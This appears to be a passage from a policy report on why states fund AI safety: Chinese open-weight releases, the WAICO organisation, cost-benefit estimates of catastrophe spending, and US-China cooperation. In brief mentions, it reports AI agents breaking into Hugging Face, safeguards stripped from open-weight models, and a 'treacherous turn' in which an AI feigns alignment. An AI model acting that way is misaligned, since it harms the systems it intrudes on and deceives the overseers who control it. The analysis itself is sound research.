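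Companies also ignore harm to other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese model saves a firm $1 million a year but creates a 1 percent annual risk of a breach that would cost the firm $20 million and everyone else $200 million. The firm's expected loss is $200,000 a year, which leaves it with a net gain of $800,000. But everyone else's expected loss is $2 million, so society is worse off by $1.2 million. The House chairs and the companies may therefore both have judged their own interests correctly.

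Trust still has commercial value. A bank, for example, might pay more for an American model to handle customers' accounts while using a Chinese one to draft internal reports. But China has won many foreign users without first earning a reputation for safety, so it has less commercial reason to seek one.

Open weights also suit China's circumstances. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry adapting to limits on computing power. A developer that gives its model away doesn't have to provide the computers that foreign customers run it on.

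Open-weight models have a mixed global effect. A university in Kenya can study and adapt a model it could not afford to build, but a criminal can do the same. TC260's drafters acknowledge that users can remove an open model's safeguards. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind closed models at hacking, so open-weight models, China's most successful AI export, may have negative jointness.

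Some Chinese developers have become more careful. According to Concordia AI, Moonshot has restricted how much its Kimi models help with cyberattacks, and the developer of GLM-5.3 released that model in stages. The government has also introduced new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases. Chinese officials evidently can restrict what leaves the country, but they have so far allowed open-weight releases to continue.

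### An organisation in Shanghai

Free models help China's diplomacy too. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. China has also built its own institutions, starting with the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that the founders presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The association gave foreign officials a Chinese partner to talk to, but it is a network of existing organisations and has no government laboratory like Britain's.

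At a conference in Shanghai that July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Fudan University. China also released its non-binding Global AI Governance Action Plan there, whose 13 points cover computing infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries as well as safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad.

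For a year, no country formally announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Then 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent body that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). By then WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

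So far, China's influence through WAICO has mostly been in getting countries to sign up. The organisation was not yet fully operational in November, so it has hardly had a chance to change how its members test or regulate AI. It plans to focus on practical partnerships and on building skills in developing countries. Xi has promised these countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

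Training could do good, for example by teaching an engineer from Ethiopia to secure a hospital's network. It could also create customers for Chinese technology and supporters for Chinese standards. Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO, which is outside the United Nations system, as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure.

### Does Beijing mean it?

The best evidence that Beijing's concern is sincere is what officials and experts write in Chinese. TC260 gives Chinese companies much the same warnings about shutdown and deception that Western researchers publish. In a commentary on the CAC's website, quoted by China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab says the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The order of that list may reflect Beijing's priorities, but a party so concerned with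 control has its own reason to fear uncontrolled AI.

Sceptics can point to how Beijing reacts when safety might slow its AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other American AI leaders called for slower development of the most advanced models. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* (Hürriyet Daily News) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety.

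That reaction doesn't settle the question, because a slowdown could have left China permanently in second place, and even a government that was afraid of AI might have suspected a trick. Trump also opposed restraint. At the White House in September, he resisted curbs while Xi urged that AI stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a similar split in November. Xi risks little by calling for cooperation when the other side is likely to refuse.

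China's domestic rules are a better guide to its sincerity, because Beijing can impose them without American consent. Chinese companies must spend time and money complying with binding content rules before every launch, while the guidance on loss of control is voluntary. This suggests that officials worry about catastrophe but are less willing to burden companies to prevent it than to maintain political control. If the planned AI law required tests for loss of control and biological misuse, the case for sincerity would be much stronger.

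Some forms of cooperation require little sincerity from either side. At the September summit, China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Chan (2026), in *China and the US are competing for AI dominance*, reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had described a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. If a Chinese company's AI agents accidentally broke into an American power company's systems, Beijing would want to explain before Washington retaliated. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that shared protocols and verification research may be well suited to cooperation between rivals, and verification would let each side rely less on the other's word.

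The channel will work only if Beijing hears about an incident in time and is willing to admit it. Chinese officials have often punished people who reported bad news. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. Fear of similar treatment might deter an engineer from telling the regulator that a company had lost control of its AI agents.

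## What a state would pay to prevent catastrophe, counting only its own citizens

Even if AI safety did nothing for a country's army, markets or standing abroad, the government would still have a selfish reason to pay for it, because a global catastrophe would kill its own citizens along with everyone else. For a large country, its share of the global benefit may alone justify a great deal of spending.

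### When one member gains enough to pay

Mancur Olson, who co-wrote the 1966 study of NATO, described such cases in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains more from a public good than the whole good costs. That member has reason to pay even if nobody else does. A company that owns half the ships in a harbour may build a lighthouse alone, and the local fishermen then use it for free. The United States was probably in the company's position when it paid to guard Soviet warheads.

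A privileged group can still get too little of the good, because the company won't pay for extra brightness that only the fishermen need.

### Putting a price on a small risk

To weigh lives against dollars, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death rather than to save a particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work.

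A country's own benefit from a fall in risk is its population, times the fall in each person's risk of death, times this value. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculated this benefit for the United States from a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

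They assumed that the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe that decade by 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme would therefore cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points:

330 million × 0.00055 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

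This is equivalent to saving 181,500 American lives. Shulman and Thornley assumed that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discounted it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. They expected the programme to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the kind of test that American agencies apply to road safety, even counting only benefits to Americans. It also passes without counting future generations, because about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

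Several of these assumptions are cautious. The US Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range. With the higher value, a 3 percent discount rate and the 0.5-point fall in risk that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefit is about $8 trillion.

The assumed fall in risk is much harder to defend than the value of a life. Shulman and Thornley relied mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risk over a century at 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade, and the programme would need to remove about a twentieth of that to achieve the assumed fall. If it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, it would cost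 more than it was worth to Americans. None of these figures can be checked against a past catastrophe, because none on this scale has happened.

Very little of the money would go to AI. Shulman and Thornley list costs of about $300 billion for biosecurity and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The biosecurity spending is also better supported by evidence. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, and by one estimate Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual risk of such a pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biosecurity measures would cost a year.

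AI has no comparable record, but $10 billion is much easier to justify. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the United States would break even if the money lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000.

### Jones's larger answer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones arrives at far larger sums for AI alone. Jones starts from Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that high. Jones admits that the comparison is limited, since the pandemic was short and 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

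In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and work that makes AI safer. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ (delta) is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and a low guess of 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on safety.

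In the full model, Jones assumed that money could remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range of answers.

| Assumption changed | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
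|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

When spending is very effective, the best amount to spend is lower because the same protection costs less. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, drawing the risk from a range of 0 to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

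Those zeros come from small risks and ineffective spending. Jones gives a rough rule for when to spend nothing. It multiplies the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the first dollar isn't worth spending. Under his main assumptions, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would drop from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero.

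Nobody has the evidence to settle whether money is that effective, so Jones's percentages are a poor guide to a budget. His broader claim, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", is easier to accept. He made it in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, where he said he couldn't give an exact number.

### The same calculation for a small country

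Singapore has about six million people. If a programme lowered the risk of catastrophe by the same one in 1,000, each Singaporean would be as much safer as each American, but the total benefit would be far smaller:

6 million × 0.00055 × $7 million = $23 billion

After discounting, this is about $12 billion, or 3 percent of the programme's cost. The table repeats the calculation for other populations, valuing every life at the same $7 million. The last column shows how much $10 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe for a state to find it worth funding alone.

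| | Population | Own share of a one-in-1,000 fall in risk | Fall in risk that justifies $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 450 million | $881 billion | 1 in 88,000 |
| United States | 330 million | $646 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
| Britain | 69 million | $135 billion | 1 in 13,500 |
| Singapore | 6 million | $12 billion | 1 in 1,200 |

The EU as a whole could justify the $400 billion programme, but none of its members could do so alone. Even Germany would get a benefit worth only about $160 billion. Countries can also jointly fund work that is too expensive for even the largest of them. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by one in 1,000. The benefit to the United States would be worth $646 billion, so it would not fund the measure alone, but it would gain if other countries paid more than $354 billion.

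A state's own share depends on income as well as population. People with less money pay less to avoid a risk, which lowers the value of a statistical life, though their lives matter no less. In a country of 50 million people where that value was $500,000 (an invented figure), the state's own share would be about $7 billion, less than Singapore's.

Size has an even sharper effect in Jones's model. If his main assumptions describe the United States acting alone, a country equally rich per person but with less than about a quarter of the US population should spend nothing by itself, because its money would buy too little safety for too few citizens.

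Smaller countries can still justify cheap projects if they think the projects will reduce the risk. Suppose Britain had paid the full £27 million for the Alignment Project. The benefit to its own citizens would have equalled the cost if the research lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 3.75 million.

### What governments actually spend

No government appears to publish its total spending on AI safety, but the budgets of the specialist institutes give a rough idea. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the budget of CAISI, the American testing centre, at $11 million. Its parent agency, NIST, has $55 million for all its AI research and measurement, including CAISI, according to a letter from members of Congress (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

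Britain's institute is much larger, at about $80 million a year. In 2024 most of the others had around $10 million each. If the other eight members of the international network still have budgets of that size, the ten together spend about $170 million a year. Britain's extra £120 million ($161 million, as converted by Hürriyet Daily News) would nearly double that if the institute spent it all in one year.

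This estimate leaves out China, military testing, university grants and company spending on safety. It also includes work on fraud and other harms well short of catastrophe. Even so, one percent of American GDP, more than $310 billion, is about 1,800 times the institutes' combined budgets. Shulman and Thornley allow far less for AI, up to $1 billion a year, but even $1 billion is about six times those budgets and 90 times CAISI's.

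A general shortage of money for AI doesn't explain the gap. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* puts the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, though the contracts can run for several years and some of the money may never be spent. In July the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

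### Why they spend less, and what a national benefit would change

Some officials think the risk is very small. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But Shulman and Thornley note that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. An official who puts the risk at 0.1 percent has good reason, in Jones's model, to spend nothing. A larger national private benefit wouldn't change that official's estimate, but it would make the disagreement less important, because tests that prevent enough break-ins at hospitals are worth paying for even if the chance of catastrophe is zero.

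Others accept the risk but doubt that more money would reduce it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a June debate over a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed.

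One safety measure can also reduce the value of another. If safer laboratories halve the chance of an outbreak, a system that halves the chance of an outbreak becoming a catastrophe removes only half as much risk as it would have alone. A national benefit gives officials results they can count, but it does much less to support research on controlling AI systems that nobody has built yet.

Elections make the problem worse, because a government must pay for prevention now and voters may never notice a disaster that didn't happen. Shulman and Thornley point out that politicians and regulators therefore have little incentive to press for this spending. Britain announced its extra money only after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during tests.

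National benefits probably help most with this obstacle, because many of them arrive before the next election. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises that the October package will give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI. The package includes £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in British infrastructure. In the United States, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million for 2027. The reasons Gates and Szakal list include the adoption of American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". But the money would also pay for tests of chemical and biological threats, so a request that appeals to national advantage could help protect other countries too.

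The incentive to race is harder to overcome. Jones told Gilson that AI laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would be safer if they slowed down. Governments can reason the same way. Jones's model takes AI development as given and covers only how much to spend on making it safer, so it leaves out what a country might lose by delaying. If safety work requires a delay, a government may reject it even when it would cost little money.

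A larger national benefit from safety could make racing either more or less attractive. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country slightly better at coping with AI accidents could build a decisive competitive advantage over time. A government that believed this would have a reason to fund safety even during a race. But if safety work also makes AI more useful to the army, winning the race becomes more valuable.

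Finally, each large country may hope that another will pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme costs $400 billion and would be worth $600 billion to the United States and the same to China. Either country would gain $200 billion by paying for it alone, but $600 billion if the other paid. So both may wait, and the programme may never start, even though each would rather pay for it alone than go without.

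A national private benefit weakens the temptation to wait for the other country to pay. If paying brought a private benefit of $100 billion, the gain from paying alone would rise to $300 billion, still only half the gain from letting the other country pay. Waiting stops being tempting only when the private benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost. A government would then fund the programme even if it cared nothing about catastrophe, but it would have reason to cut any part that brought no private benefit.

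## What the cases share: which national measures also lower global risk

The same government can help other countries a lot with one safety measure and not at all with another. The United States helps repair software that the whole world uses, but keeps its benchmark for frontier models secret. Britain gives away its testing platform but keeps many of its findings private. Comparing types of measure is therefore more useful than ranking countries.

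### Seven measures compared

Nobody has measured the jointness of these measures, so the last column gives judgements based on the cases.

| Measure | National benefit | Effect on other countries | Jointness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching widely used software | Fewer break-ins at home | The same repair protects foreign users, though those who update slowly face more attacks for a while | High |
| Guarding model weights | A longer lead over rivals | Thieves everywhere have to wait until open-weight models catch up | High, but only for months |
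| Misuse filters and tests | Fewer crimes against citizens | Protection wherever companies sell the same model, though some criminals switch to others | High if the safeguards apply worldwide, low if they apply in one country |
| Military controllability research | Weapons that obey their commanders | Fewer accidents, but secret findings and rivals who may rush to keep up | Low, possibly negative |
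| Open alignment research | Skilled staff, reputation and access to companies | Any developer can use the results | High |
| Market rules | More trust from buyers, though the evidence is weak | Companies may sell the safer model everywhere | High for frontier models, low for uses such as hiring |
| Slowing development | Time to prepare, at the risk of falling behind | More time for everyone if rivals slow down too | High if rivals follow, negative if a less careful rival takes the lead |

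To add much to global protection, a measure needs both a large national benefit and high jointness, because a state's contribution depends largely on the product of the two. Patching has both. Open alignment research has high jointness, but its benefits to the country that pays for it are indirect, and Britain has been an unreliable funder. Military commanders badly want controllable weapons, but little of the research on controlling them reaches anyone else.

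Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can remove the model's safeguards. A company that guards its weights therefore protects people everywhere, but not for long, because open-weight models catch up. In hacking, they catch up in about half a year, and the delay helps most if people use it to repair their software.

The value of slowing down depends on what rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which takes up Dario Amodei's call for slower development, models a game in which developers can race or hold back while safety advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, racing is stable, and under the main assumptions rivals who start out even can't sustain a permanent slowdown. But the threat of a future race can give each of them a reason to hold back now.

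Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each gain 10 a year while both hold back. A country that breaks away gains 16 in the first year, but then both race, and each gains only 4 a year because racing is dangerous. The country that broke away gets 6 more in the first year and 6 less in every later year, so a government that looks more than two years ahead would hold back. If racing were safer and each country gained 9 a year from it, the gain from breaking away would take six years of racing to disappear. The threat of a race also fails to deter a country that can race in secret.

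### How protection crosses borders

Knowledge spreads even between rivals. Because AI researchers have long published openly, Blomquist and colleagues expect safety techniques to influence the whole field eventually, even if patents or trade secrets delay them. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. But research helps only people who can apply it. A health ministry with no AI engineers gains little from a new method of inspecting a model's inner workings.

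That ministry gains more from a product sold worldwide, because a safer model protects even users who know nothing about how it works. But the ministry doesn't control this protection. A company can relax its safeguards, or a foreign government can make it withdraw the model, as happened with Anthropic's Fable.

Copied rules give a country more control if it can enforce them. Writing a law based on Europe's is easy, but making a foreign developer obey it takes inspectors, expertise and a market the developer wants to keep. South Korea's fines, for instance, are probably too small to worry a large company.

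Secrecy keeps other countries from learning what a state has found, though repairs to products sold worldwide can still protect people abroad. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI advances quickly while evidence of its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. When a state keeps its test results secret, other governments have even less evidence for making this choice.

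### Displacement

Todd Sandler, who helped develop the joint products model, has also studied what happens when countries protect themselves against terrorists. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks harder, from proactive measures, which weaken the terrorists through actions such as arrests or raids on their camps.

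American and other airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. Hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose greatly over the next three years. Terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings. When the United States fortified its embassies, terrorists attacked diplomats outside the grounds instead. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler add that attacks may move from well-protected countries to less protected ones.

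A country that defends itself against terrorism can divert attacks to other countries, and it has little reason to take that harm into account. It also has little reason to consider how breaking up a terrorist group benefits the group's other targets, which can free ride on its efforts. Governments acting alone may therefore build too many barriers and make too few arrests.

The same could happen with AI-assisted crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang attacks 100 hospitals a year in one country. The country improves its defences and suffers only 40 attacks, but the gang redirects 45 of the other 60 to hospitals abroad. Attacks fall by 15 worldwide but rise by 45 in other countries, so the defences have negative jointness.

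Security measures do not always displace attacks. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, studied attacks on American targets between 1994 and 2013. After the security measures that followed 11 September 2001, attacks fell both inside and outside the United States, whereas displacement should have increased attacks on Americans abroad. Most foreign groups hostile to the country were busy with local conflicts, and few could strike distant targets. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, a study of animal rights and environmental terrorism, also found no displacement, and several government actions had benefits beyond the crimes they targeted.

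The difference probably lies in how easily attackers can switch targets. Most terrorists can't easily move their operations to another continent, but a hacker can scan hospitals in 50 countries from the same desk. Defences around one country's networks are therefore more likely to push attacks into other countries than airport security was. A patch for software used worldwide largely avoids this problem because it closes the same hole everywhere.

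Criminals can also download an open-weight model if a filter stops them from misusing one company's chatbot. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have altered many open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. But the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that well-resourced groups will account for most of the risk from them. A lone criminal may have to settle for a weaker model, in which case the filter has still done some good.

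Developers may also move their work to countries with lighter rules, a risk Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". The country they leave then loses its oversight as well as the jobs. The EU's rules are harder to escape by moving because they cover any model sold in Europe.

### When safety work makes AI more capable

Some safety research also makes AI more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. This can make a model safer and better at its tasks. Testing can also lead to more powerful AI. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find the limits of what it can do, and some developers now build that instruction into their products because it improves performance.

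Blomquist and colleagues call this problem the "safety-capability paradox". They think some safety work, such as monitoring tools, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, separates fairly cleanly from capabilities. Alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are harder to separate.

A more reliable model is also a better product and a better weapon, so safety work that raises capability tends to bring a larger national benefit. A government that follows its own interests may therefore favour the safety research that is riskiest to share. It may also label ordinary AI development as safety work, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing", so its safety budget can grow without an increase in actual safety work. Even open alignment research has high jointness only if it improves people's control over AI more than it increases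 the danger.

### Does global safety begin at home?

Blomquist and colleagues, including researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2025 for a "local first" approach. Countries would begin with dangers they can manage themselves, such as unreliable infrastructure, and global rules would be built from their national ones. Blomquist and colleagues give three precedents.

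The first case is nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by stationing at least two inspectors at every plant and calculating the probabilities of different accidents. Blomquist and colleagues say such domestic improvements eventually contributed to international standards.

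*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) traces international rules for certifying aircraft and running airlines to local and national worries about particular carriers. It adds that aviation safety improved dramatically as rules became stricter, and that the United States put oversight under one federal agency in 1958. With food, contamination outbreaks led to regional measures that gradually contributed to international standards.

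This approach lets governments use existing regulators. It also keeps responsibility clear, since a leading developer could otherwise treat a global problem as everyone else's job. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that many researchers who compare AI with nuclear power are similarly optimistic that domestic regulation can build on proven methods.

The history does not always fit this argument, because international rules can come before national ones or follow quickly after a disaster that crosses borders. Governments signed an international convention on civil aviation in Chicago in 1944, 14 years before Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration. After Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe in 1986, governments took only months to agree on a convention for notifying one another of nuclear accidents.

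### A risk with no second chance

All three precedents also depended on people surviving the early failures and changing the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that aviation accepts some failures but invests heavily in learning from each one. Learning this way would be impossible after a disaster that killed everyone or left AI permanently in control.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates existential risks from catastrophes that affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery. Survivors of an engineered pandemic could improve their defences after a terrible loss of life, but an existential disaster would leave nobody able to do so.

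States might learn the necessary lessons from smaller failures first. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that nuclear policy matured partly through near misses, and that most AI failures today are arguably observable and gradual too. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many people called the incident a "warning shot", according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The immediate harm was limited, but similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done far more. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) found that the incident exposed deep flaws in both the companies' security and the government's oversight.

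Near misses are useful only if people recognise them. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet, people might have taken the attack for an ordinary crime. *Beyond Training* recommends that AI follow aviation in keeping incident reports separate from legal liability, so that companies have less reason to hide mistakes.

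A near miss must also resemble the disaster it warns of. Grey and Segerie describe a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims until it is capable enough to pursue its own. Studying such a system's earlier mistakes, however carefully, might give no useful warning.

Time may also be short. The United States took five years to issue new fire safety rules in response to the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. AI developers replace their models many times over in that period. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI governance must work at "software speed" because AI spreads much more easily than nuclear technology.

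The local-first argument therefore works fairly well for hacking, fraud and limited accidents with AI agents. It is much weaker for an irreversible loss of control, unless national regulators act before anything goes wrong. They could require developers to show in advance that their risks are below a set limit, as nuclear regulators do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes nuclear regulation as reactive but says AI companies need not repeat that mistake. Preventing "an AI Three Mile Island" would also protect public trust and the industry's profits, which gives countries with large AI companies a selfish reason to act early.

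Blomquist and colleagues concede that adding safety measures after powerful models are in use would probably be far harder. States that start with local measures therefore have little time to delay.

### Where rivals could cooperate

National measures can't settle everything between the United States and China, but working together on safety carries its own dangers. Bucknall and colleagues name four:

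- The research could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- A rival could abuse its access, for instance by hiding a way into shared software.

They assess four areas of technical work for these dangers.

| Area | What makes cooperation possible | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
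| Verification, or checking claims about AI systems | Rivals can limit checks to agreed facts | Inspectors could learn how a data centre protects itself, or a rival could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident | They mostly record what both sides already know | Countries could push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and testing software | Each side could notice how the other uses it | A rival could use it to build harmful systems |
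| Evaluations of models | Tests for bias or false information reveal few secrets | Tests of hacking ability could reveal sensitive knowledge or ways to make models more capable |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Each side could check what the other had agreed to show without seeing everything else. Rivals could develop AI verification tools openly and pay outsiders to look for hidden flaws in them.

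States could also agree on standards for guarding model weights while keeping their own defences secret, much as countries have agreed on security requirements for cryptographic equipment. This would better protect each of them, and the rest of the world, against thieves.

Bucknall and colleagues rank these areas by danger and leave the benefits to future research. A protocol that records what both sides already do is safe to share partly because it changes little. Verification could do more for global safety because it might show whether a country that promised to slow down is secretly racing ahead.

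### Size, developers and ministries

A large state can justify some global safety work by the benefit to its own citizens, while a small one usually needs partners or a direct benefit at home. Size matters less when everyone's safety depends on the least careful country. Large states then have a selfish reason to pay for better safeguards in other countries, as the United States did for Soviet warheads.

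Countries that host frontier developers can reduce risk at its source, and a single rule in Washington or Beijing can change models used worldwide. These countries also have the most to lose from slowing down. Countries without such developers give up less by supporting a slowdown, but they have less power to cause one and may worry more about being cut off from the best models. After the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, G7 leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their own access, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* Countries outside the scheme would benefit only if its members shared what they learned or repaired software that others use.

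Blomquist and colleagues see a possible role for "safety entrepreneurs", countries with advanced AI that stay out of the rivalry and can share their findings more freely. But the countries with the most advanced AI are also rivals.

Who else benefits from a state's AI safety work often depends on which ministry funds it. Defence ministries have good reasons to keep their findings secret, while science ministries gain more from publishing. Treating AI safety as a national security issue can attract more money, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that it may narrow the range of risks a government considers and make international cooperation harder. Britain's AI Security Institute published much of its work under a science ministry, and its move to the prime minister's office could change that. But military-funded work can also be open, as DARPA's free testing tools show.
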